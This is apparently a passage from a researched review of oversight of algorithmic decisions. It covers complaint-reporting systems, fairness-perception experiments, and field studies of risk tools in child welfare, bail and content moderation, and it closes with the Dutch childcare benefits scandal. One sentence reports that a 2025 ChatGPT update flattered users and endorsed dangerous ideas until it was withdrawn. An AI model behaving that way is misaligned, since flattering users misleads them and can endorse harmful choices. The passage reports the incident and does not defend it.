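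In all three patterns, applicants with similar finances were equally likely to complain, whatever their race, sex or age, so the simulation didn't test what happens when a group complains less often for other reasons. A group with a relative risk of 1.7 and a relative reporting rate of 0.6 would have an over-representation of 1.02, too low to reach any of the thresholds. Real complaints would also come in much more slowly. If one refused applicant in a hundred complained, 519 reports would take about 52,000 refusals.

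### A permanent system for collecting reports

Jessica Dai, who was first author on the scribe study and the mortgage test, has also worked on a general design for collecting reports about AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which anyone affected by a particular AI tool can report a bad experience. An administrator decides in advance what sort of pattern in the reports would lead to action, then combines the reports over time.

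The proposal is meant to correct the tool as well as the individual case, unlike most complaint systems. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing them together. The vaccine database, by contrast, exists to find side effects that appear unusually often.

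It also differs from public lists of AI incidents, which mostly collect news stories about many systems. These lists can't show whether one bank's software harms one group more than others, because nobody knows how many people used each system without incident.

Users sometimes report faults informally, through social media. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within about a week after users complained online that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. A credit score that penalises career gaps affects fewer people and is less entertaining to post about.

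The effect of a reporting system depends heavily on who runs it. A company that collects reports about its own tool can investigate and repair it quickly, but can also ignore what it finds. A hospital or bank that buys the tool can change how its staff use it and put pressure on the supplier. An outside organisation can go to the press or to court, but usually has little information about the tool and no secure funding. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gathered data from volunteers which showed that YouTube's recommendations served non-English speakers worse. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything because of the study.

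Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They conceded that reports can be too few, too biased or deliberately misleading, and argued that only a real system would show how serious these problems are.

Some narrower schemes exist besides the right to complain to a regulator under the EU's AI Act. California has an online portal where developers and members of the public can report serious incidents involving the most advanced AI models (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). But according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal website, the state "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation, notes that the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and that the law doesn't cover systems that governments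 use to score people for benefits or fraud. The portal is for catastrophic risks, so it would be of little use to someone who was refused a loan.

The closest existing scheme for discrimination is a form that the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch launched in May 2025. In the press release for the launch, *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025), AlgorithmWatch promises to investigate reports and confront companies and politicians with the evidence. People can describe what happened, upload letters or screenshots, and stay anonymous. On the page with the form, *Report algorithmic discrimination!*, the organisation explains that it can't give legal advice and refers people to equality bodies for that.

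The page also warns that software may disadvantage groups nobody would think to look for, such as female dog owners over 40 in one postcode. Detailed descriptions could help an investigator notice such a group. But to test whether it was over-represented, AlgorithmWatch would need many reports about the same tool, and would need to know the group's share of all applicants, which usually only the company that runs the tool could work out.

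## Surveys and interviews with people subject to AI decisions

How fair someone thinks a decision was probably partly determines whether she appeals or reports it. Most research on this uses vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases. Participants read, for example, that a bank has refused a loan, and the researchers randomly vary which safeguards the bank offers. If participants who read about a right of appeal rate the bank as fairer than the other participants do, the right of appeal caused the difference. Researchers can test safeguards this way before any bank offers them, but the participants haven't been refused a loan themselves.

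Perceived fairness has several parts. Informational fairness is whether people think the organisation told them enough. Procedural fairness is whether they think it decided in a proper way, such as by treating everyone consistently and allowing corrections. Distributive fairness is whether they think the outcome itself is fair. An applicant could think that a bank explained its refusal well and still consider the refusal unjust. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies that used these and other definitions, almost all with participants from Western democracies.

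### Kim's rejected loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested three safeguards together. Their 267 participants read that a bank had rejected a loan application from someone called Kim, who wanted either to buy a house or to go on holiday. The researchers varied the rest of the story, making 24 versions in all, and each participant read one.

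- **Explanation:** Kim learned how much each piece of information had counted and what changes would have led to approval, or got no reasons at all.
- **Oversight:** a bank employee checked the decision if the software's confidence was low, or the process was fully automated.
- **Contestability:** Kim could object and send new information, could ask a different person for a fresh decision, or couldn't contest the decision.

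Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for 22% of the variation in them, once the other factors were set aside. The right to contest the decision raised ratings of procedural fairness and accounted for 14% of the variation. The two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly. Oversight had no detectable effect on ratings of procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The results were similar for the house and the holiday.

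The two positive results partly follow from what the questions covered. One informational fairness question was whether the bank had given thorough information, and a participant who read that Kim got no reasons would naturally disagree. The procedural fairness score was the average of seven answers, including one on whether Kim could get the decision corrected. The right to contest accounted for 46% of the variation in that answer, but only 10% of the variation in the answer on whether Kim had a voice in the process.

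On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with a chance to send new information and −0.65 with a fresh decision by another person. They also gave negative ratings to Kim's influence over the outcome in all three cases. An appeal made the process seem better, but participants still tended to disagree that Kim had much say.

Procedural fairness was more closely related to overall fairness than informational fairness was. Participants who rated the procedure one point higher rated the whole process 0.87 points higher, compared with 0.27 for information. These are correlations between answers to one questionnaire, so they don't prove that a bank would gain more from offering appeals than from writing better letters.

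Participants who read about human oversight rated the process slightly less consistent and slightly more biased, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. In written comments, 39 participants said algorithms help remove human bias, and some thought an algorithm couldn't be biased at all, a mistake that could benefit a bank whose software penalises career gaps.

### Who makes the final decision

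The same group later found that human involvement had a large effect. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people read about a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the system's output led directly to a warning letter, while in the other, the system flagged an address and a civil servant decided whether to send the letter.

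Participants rated the process 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. They also rated the decision-maker higher on ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the people concerned. The civil servant's involvement accounted for 32% of the variation in ability ratings, 24% in integrity ratings and 18% in benevolence ratings. But the average benevolence rating was below the midpoint in both versions, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without.

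Ability and integrity were related to perceived fairness, but benevolence wasn't once the researchers took the other two into account. Each additional point in the rating for ability went with 0.42 more points of perceived fairness, and each additional point for integrity went with 0.63. The experiment varied only whether an official decided, not what the official was like, so it doesn't show that a city should make its officials look competent and principled rather than kind. In separate analyses, ability could account for 1.40 points of the difference in fairness and integrity for 1.23, although the whole difference was only 1.25. The two ratings must overlap heavily, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

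Yurrita and colleagues suggest that human involvement mattered this time because the official made the decision instead of supervising the software. That seems plausible, since a bank employee in the loan experiment stepped in only when the software's confidence was low, so participants couldn't be sure that anyone had looked at Kim's application.

People may want a human to have the final say without caring much how carefully that person checks the AI's recommendation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority, even if the review was minimal. It closed fully among white and conservative participants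 but only partly among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting risk "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a seriously flawed process seem legitimate. In the terms used earlier, oversight can improve perceived fairness even when it is neither meaningful nor effective.

### Real reasons and empty ones

Giving reasons can also make automated decisions seem nearly as fair as human ones. For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), Henning and Langenbach of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge three official decisions about an asylum seeker's transfer, a place in a bilingual daycare centre and admission to a master's programme. Each decision came in a letter that either carried a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

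The letters gave one of four kinds of reason or none. The table shows how much each kind raised perceived fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with giving no reason.

| Reason given | Example from the daycare letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The allocation follows the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity, distance and starting date | +0.34 | +0.48 |
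| Rule and counterfactual | Considering centres further away could have led to an offer | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and cause | The centres you chose have no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case raised fairness ratings the most, and they did so more for automated decisions than for human ones. With such reasons, people rated human decisions only about 0.2 points fairer than automated ones, compared with roughly half a point or more otherwise. Causal and counterfactual reasons did about equally well overall, so this study gives a bank little reason to choose one over the other.

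The empty reason contains no information, since a public authority has to follow the applicable regulations anyway, but it still raised perceived fairness by about a third of a point. When a human decided university admissions, people rated the empty reason about as highly as the individual reasons. An authority could therefore improve its survey results by adding one sentence that would not help anyone prepare an appeal.

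Respondents also made little distinction between outcomes and procedures. Henning and Langenbach asked about both, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.88. Women rated the decisions between 0.2 and 0.3 points less fair than men did, although both read the same letters. If a real authority found such a difference among its applicants, it couldn't conclude that it had treated women worse.

### What people think of the outcome

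A favourable decision can affect how fair people consider an AI system more than any safeguard does. In an experiment by Pfeuffer and others with 929 people, a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of how fair participants considered an AI system that allocated resources. An organisation that surveys everyone it decides about will therefore get better ratings if it accepts more people, whether or not it treats those it rejects fairly.

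People's judgements of outcomes across groups can also differ from the usual fairness measures. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most with some technical training, about a cancer test for two racial groups. In one example, a model trained only on patients from group A was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on group B was right 78%. Participants then rated three possible final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both groups, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

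Participants preferred equal accuracy when the two groups' models had performed equally well, or when they didn't know how the models had performed. When performance differed, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept unequal results if they think the groups really differ, for example because the disease is harder to detect in one of them.

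That conclusion is reasonable when the alternative is 83% for everyone, which would make the test worse for group A, but it is much harder to defend when the alternative is 88% for everyone, which would help group B and harm nobody. The statistical evidence for a preference over 88% for everyone was also weaker. Participants may have doubted that 88% for both groups was achievable, or they may have favoured the numbers they had just read, a possibility the researchers mention. The sample was also unusual because, of the 380 people who started the survey, the researchers kept only those who finished it and passed several attention checks. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a fairness measure by opinion poll.

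### What people need in order to contest a decision

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. Each received a mock letter from their own city warning of an illegal rental and a possible penalty of up to €21,750. They then saw an information sheet about the AI system, which was based on one that Amsterdam had planned but hadn't used as of January 2024.

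All participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet gave a feature attribution, which listed "street code" at +3.87 and an anonymous report at +2.5. Participants found this of little use because it explained a probability, and they wanted to know which rule they had broken. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." Many also asked for the policy behind the decision so they could check whether they had complied with it.

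The hardest case was an owner who hadn't rented out the home at all. Someone with a licence can send a copy, but it is difficult to prove that no guests ever came. In this situation, some participants began to question the system itself. Many resented having to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

Participants questioned different things depending on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly asked whether the decision was correct and whether the city could legally use AI. Those who knew more also raised bias, discrimination and privacy. Only people who had worked on fairness in AI tended to question the weights in the explanation or how the developers had built the system. With just seven people at each level of knowledge, these are tendencies at best, but they fit the earlier evidence that people often miss proxies. A street code,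 for example, could easily be a proxy for income or ethnic origin.

This may be why participants wanted help from other people as well as better explanations. Many asked for an independent adviser with legal and technical knowledge who could question the city for them. They generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen, and many thought the reviewer should understand AI. Some suggested that people who had received the same letter should compare their cases, because a group could find a pattern of errors that no single owner would see. A city could support this fairly cheaply by referring people to a tenants' or owners' association, though this would invite more challenges to its own system.

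One participant thought the city's employees should contest the AI's output before sending any letter. Another proposed that the city contact the owner first, discuss why the system had flagged the address and only then decide whether to issue a warning. Both ideas would move some of the work of finding errors from the owner to the city.

### Do people want an appeal because it corrects errors?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people want an appeal only because the first decision might be wrong. If so, they should want an appeal more when a system makes more mistakes. In the study, 1,919 job seekers in the United States each made eight choices between two hiring systems with randomly assigned features. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

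The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a job seeker chose a system.

| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and then a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
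| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The value of an appeal hardly depended on the error rate. It changed by less than 3 percentage points between 10% and 30% wrongful rejections, which was within the margin of the test. The option of a human evaluation, the explanation and the audit also kept their value. The result for human involvement was less clear, but its value didn't rise with the error rate, although the error-correction theory predicts that it should.

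A rough calculation that isn't in the paper shows how far this is from the theory's prediction. Each percentage-point drop in wrongful rejections was worth about 1.4 points of choice. If job seekers valued an appeal only for the errors it corrects, its average value of 15.6 points would mean they expected it to correct about 55% of wrongful rejections. Its value should then have risen from about 8 points at a 10% error rate to about 23 points at 30%.

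So job seekers seem to want an appeal partly for its own sake. But people comparing two columns of features may simply count the good ones without working out how the features interact. The job seekers may also have assumed that the stated error rate already included the effect of appeals, and nobody told them how often appeals succeeded.

Job seekers valued the bias audit least, although it was the only feature designed to find differences between groups. This is understandable, since an audit can't reopen a job seeker's application. But an employer that chose safeguards by popularity would rank the one best suited to finding bias last. Job seekers also liked a human decision after AI screening almost as much as one after AI suggestions, even though no human considers the applicants an AI screens out. The screen participants saw didn't explicitly state this, so some may have missed it.

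### What perceived fairness is worth

One view is that people deserve reasons and a hearing, even if these don't change the outcome, because they show respect. Wang and colleagues note that psychologists who study procedural justice have long found that a chance to speak raises perceived fairness even when it comes too late to change the decision. Henning and Langenbach add the practical argument that people are more willing to obey and cooperate with authorities whose procedures they consider fair. The job seekers' steady interest in appeals and the interviewees' wish for someone who would listen both support this view.

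The opposing view is that such measures can make people accept an unfair system. Minimal human review satisfied most participants in the court experiments, and adding a sentence with no useful information raised the ratings of official letters. Yurrita and colleagues also mention the risk of misleading explanations, and want research on how to get people to consider a system fair when it actually is.

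The job seekers' choices support both views. If people value an appeal equally whether or not it corrects many errors, they may well value it as a sign of respect. But then a company whose appeals almost never succeed could get the same approval as one whose appeals work.

On the first view, respect also requires giving people true reasons, and a letter that refers only to "applicable regulations" doesn't give any, even if the recipient is content with it. So high ratings don't prove that an organisation has treated people with respect, let alone that its decisions are unbiased. Low ratings are more useful because they can point to a letter nobody understands or an appeal in which nobody feels heard.

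### What imagined decisions can't show

Yurrita and colleagues had participants read about a loan decision for someone else, Kim, because people who lose out themselves tend to blame the process. This makes the effect of each safeguard easier to measure, but a refused borrower might be far less impressed by a good explanation than the participants were. Each participant also read about only one decision, whereas someone who has just lost a third appeal may no longer care that they can appeal.

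None of the experiments on explanations, oversight or reasons compared a biased system with an unbiased one. In the loan experiment, the researchers left sex and marital status out of the bank's criteria because the law protects them. The official letters in Germany gave clear reasons with no hidden proxy. These studies therefore can't show whether affected people's ratings would fall if a system discriminated against them. In the European hiring and lending experiment described earlier, reviewers' ratings didn't fall when the system discriminated.

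The vignettes also measured people's opinions, not what they would do next. A clear, polite letter might give a wrongly refused applicant the facts she needs to appeal, or persuade her that there is no point. In the second case, perceived fairness would rise while fewer errors came to light. A lender could test this by sending different letters to refused applicants at random, rechecking a sample of the refusals, and comparing how many wrongly refused people appealed with each letter.

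## Records and case reports from systems in use

In records of real decisions, officials answer for what they decide, and the people affected can lose a benefit or face an investigation. Vignettes and laboratory tasks lack these consequences, which is their main weakness. But researchers rarely control who sees a tool's advice, so they often have to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Call workers and a faulty risk score

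When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Starting in August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool also gave workers a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records to predict whether someone will report the children again and whether the county will remove them from their home. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the tool flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

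After the launch, a technical fault made the tool read some records as zero, so workers saw some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares these with the scores the tool should have shown. Among children shown with scores between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the children they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

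Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They overrode 43% of the flags the tool had raised by mistake, compared with 34% of all flags. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates. Their judgment therefore helped children whose risk the tool had underestimated more than it helped families whose risk the tool had overestimated.

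This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can tell a tool's sound outputs from its faulty ones in a real job, but this kind of fault is easy to catch. The correct records were still in the county's system, and the workers had learned to read them before the tool existed. If a model working as designed gives too much weight to a family's past use of public services, a worker has no such mismatch with the records to find. De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured errors against the repaired tool, which may itself be biased.

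The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing its inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

### Racial gaps with and without workers' discretion

Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. The county then told the researchers about problems in their data, including duplicate identifiers for some children, and sent a new dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations. The table shows the corrected shares of children selected for investigation in cases where workers had a choice.

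| | Black children | White children | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The researchers emphasise that the gap was 10.8 points smaller when workers used the tool than it would have been if the tool had decided alone. However, the county never let the tool decide alone, and the gap was only 0.7 points smaller than before the tool was introduced. A change in the families reported could explain that difference. The evidence that workers stopped the tool from widening the gap is stronger than the evidence that workers and the tool together made screening fairer.

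The figures for the tool alone also depend on the cut-off. They assume that the county would investigate every child the tool rated high risk. That would be 59% of Black and white children combined, while workers investigated 47%. If the county had investigated only children in the "mandatory" group, those with the highest scores, the gap would have been 11.7 points. Black children would then have been 1.56 times as likely as white children to be investigated, compared with 1.36 times under the broader cut-off and 1.16 times under the workers' decisions. So workers' decisions were less unequal on either measure, but it is hard to say by how much.

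In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% against 46.5%), but with the corrected data it was less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also point out that an investigation can affect whether the county later removes a child, which is one of the outcomes the tool is designed to predict, and that workers don't agree they should be judged by these outcomes.

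### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, tested a similar tool in a Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers could see risk scores for a random selection of households but not for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years. It came with no explanation and did not account for the new allegation, which the team heard separately.

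Children whose teams had access to a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than other children, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them. Few studies of oversight follow the affected people this far, so even a borderline result is valuable.

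Teams with access to scores seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had access to scores, compared with 6% when teams didn't. Teams with scores also wrote more often about family structure and changes over time. Grimon and Mills suggest that having the family's history already summarized let workers focus more on the new allegation.

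The results on fairness are much weaker. Estimated differences in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but the reductions weren't statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but it came from a problem with a software command, which the researchers have since corrected.

Among children with below-median risk, teams without scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With scores, teams investigated both groups at similar rates. That would be a very large improvement, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in the comparison had 23 children.

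The trial is also a better test of the tool than of human oversight, because humans made the decisions in both groups. Legal constraints ruled out a group in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, children would probably have fared no better than they did when workers used it. The county would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool.

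The researchers weren't fully independent of the tool's developers, whose research centre supplied the scores and the random assignments. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, also helps lead the wider research programme that the trial belongs to. The hospital records came from the state's hospital association, which makes the health results more reassuring than if the developers had supplied all the data.

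### Judges who see risk scores

In June 2011, a Kentucky law introduced a recommendation that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk of missing court or being rearrested. Judges could already learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, and before the law judges had been waiving money bail in only 32% of them, according to *Who decides?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (McKay, 2025).

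In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared cases in which the law recommended against money bail with high-risk cases, for which it made no recommendation. The recommendation raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, which opened a gap between people with identical risk scores. If judges had followed the recommendation every time, white defendants would have been 3.3 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail. In practice, they were 9.3 points more likely.

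Most of this racial gap came from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the recommendation, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A state could therefore audit each judge separately, find little sign of unequal treatment, and still have a large racial gap overall.

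Kentucky's judges are elected, and Albright suggests that the recommendation protected them from political blame if someone they released committed another crime. They may have felt less protected in counties with more Black defendants. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law changed, so part of the effect could come from the levels rather than the recommendation. But judges also became more lenient in minor cases where the defendant had no risk factors, and in those cases they learned almost nothing new from a "low risk" label.

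In Virginia, judges used their discretion partly to protect young people. State courts introduced a risk score for nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the score's recommendations. Young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

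The Virginia score had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, although the data couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. There was no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

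A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that a risk assessment barely changed a judge's decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed preliminary data on 1,891 people at their first court appearance. The judge received risk scores and a recommendation only when the case number was even. The judge released 74% of these defendants on a signed promise to return, compared with 75% of the others. The assessment had no substantial effect on racial differences.

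Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. In their published counts, women were 5 percentage points more likely than men to avoid cash bail when the judge had no assessment, and 12 points more likely when the judge had one. A rough calculation from those counts suggests this increase could be due to chance. A later analysis of such recommendations, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions and no clear sign that the judge chose the right recommendations to override.

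### Why discretion narrows some gaps and widens others

The effect of discretion depends partly on whether the tool or the reviewers would produce the larger gap alone. Suppose reviewers follow the tool in a share *a* of cases, chosen without regard to merit, and decide the rest as they would have done without it. If *a* is the same for both groups, then

final gap = *a* × tool's gap + (1 − *a*) × reviewers' own gap

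Under these assumptions, reviewers who override the tool narrow its gap if their own gap is smaller, and widen it otherwise. Allegheny's workers had a gap of 7.8 points before they had the tool, and the tool alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 points. As in the biography experiment, random overrides would also have narrowed the gap, so the narrowing doesn't prove that workers spotted biased scores.

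The formula fails for Kentucky because judges didn't follow the recommendation equally often for both groups. The racial gap was about 1 point in judges' decisions before the law and 3.3 points in the recommendations. Equal adherence would have produced a gap between 1 and 3.3 points, but the actual gap was 9.3. For defendants at low or moderate risk, full adherence would have raised the share avoiding money bail from 32% to 100%. The actual increase was about a quarter of that for white defendants and a seventh for Black defendants. Because the recommendation was to be lenient, judges who ignored it denied defendants a benefit, and they did so more often for Black defendants.

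The organisation of the work may explain why adherence was more even in child welfare. Allegheny's workers served one county, and supervisors had to approve some overrides. Colorado's teams had to reach unanimous decisions. Kentucky's cases went to 433 judges, many of them in counties with very different populations. None of the studies randomly varied how reviewers worked together, so this explanation is only plausible. But it suggests that an organisation should compare override rates between offices as well as between groups, since each office can treat its own applicants evenly while the organisation as a whole doesn't.

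Discretion can also serve a purpose that the tool ignores, as it did for young defendants in Virginia. This makes decisions fairer only if youth should count in a defendant's favour, and the data can't show whether it should.

### Appeals against online moderation

Online platforms report many more appeals than banks or courts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), users can contest a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that users can appeal through the platform's own complaints system or go to an independent dispute body.

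Pingen (2026) reports the Commission's figures from February 2026 in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. An appeals system that corrects this many mistakes is clearly useful. But platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so users contested only a small share.

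Independent bodies reverse a larger share of the decisions they review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes about six social media platforms. About 12,400 were eligible, and the centre decided more than 10,200.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
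| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| Decided for the user by default because the platform didn't send the content | 7,378 |

The Appeals Centre's reversal rate is 59% for decisions where it reviewed the content, and 88% when default decisions are also counted. The default decisions contain no information about whether the platform was right. They mostly concern suspended accounts, and the Appeals Centre disagreed with the platform in only 35% of the suspension cases where it did see the content, of which there were fewer than 150.

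The Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it reviewed, but that rate depends heavily on one kind of dispute. Almost half of the cases concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those, compared with 48% of all other cases. If fewer people had brought such disputes, the overall rate would have been lower even if the platforms had moderated in the same way.

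Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee that anything changes, because these decisions aren't binding. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. The final result matched the body's position in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Some of them work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, although the low figure for Meta doesn't make the system look effective.

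These reversal rates can't show whether a platform treats one group of users worse. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts from each of two groups, and the appeal reviewers never make a mistake.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 100 (10%) | 100 (5%) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 90 (1%) | 160 (2%) |
| Reversal rate | 53% | 38% |

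The platform makes wrong decisions about group B twice as often, yet group B has the lower reversal rate. The reversal rate is the share of appeals that were justified, so it depends on how likely people are to appeal wrong decisions and how likely they are to appeal correct ones. When few people appeal, small differences in who appeals can hide a large difference in treatment. As with complaint counts, the remedy is to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those nobody contested.

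Studying appeals together can still reveal patterns. The Appeals Centre found frequent errors in cases about hateful content targeting groups including Roma people, migrants and religious minorities. These findings give a platform good reason to examine how it applies its hate speech rules, even though the 70% reversal rate doesn't measure how common such errors are.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

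A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and sometimes show how it happened. One such case is enough to refute the claim that human review or a right to object always prevents serious harm. But it can't show how common the failure is, because cases usually become famous when something goes badly wrong. It also rarely shows how much each fault contributed.

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling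 of nationality data.

The tax authority didn't tell parents about the risk score. Many received letters that stopped their benefits or demanded more evidence without making clear what was missing. Others had to repay tens of thousands of euros because the authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a minor shortfall in their paperwork or payments. Some parents later asked for their files and received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. Parents therefore had no basis for suspecting that nationality had played a part.

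According to Amnesty, the human reviewers received no information about why the model had rated an application as high risk. They could ask parents for documents, but they couldn't see that nationality had raised the score or judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. Allegheny's workers also got a score without reasons, but they could compare it with a new allegation and with the records behind it.

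Parents could object to the tax authority and then go to court, but for years this did little to correct the pattern. The National Ombudsman investigated the authority's treatment of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency, and in 2017 criticised the decision to stop their benefits and the long delays in handling their objections. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the authority's strict repayment rule until October 2019, so before then parents could lose even when they had the facts right.

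A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. Officials have since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

The case shows that a system can harm thousands of people for years despite having human reviewers, an objection procedure and access to courts. The risk model may not have caused most of that harm. The 232 families came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their agency, and the repayment rule would have been just as harsh with a fair model. Better explanations might have exposed the use of nationality earlier, but they wouldn't have changed the rule. Someone had to review the policy itself, and reviewers who check individual applications usually have no authority to do that.

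### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

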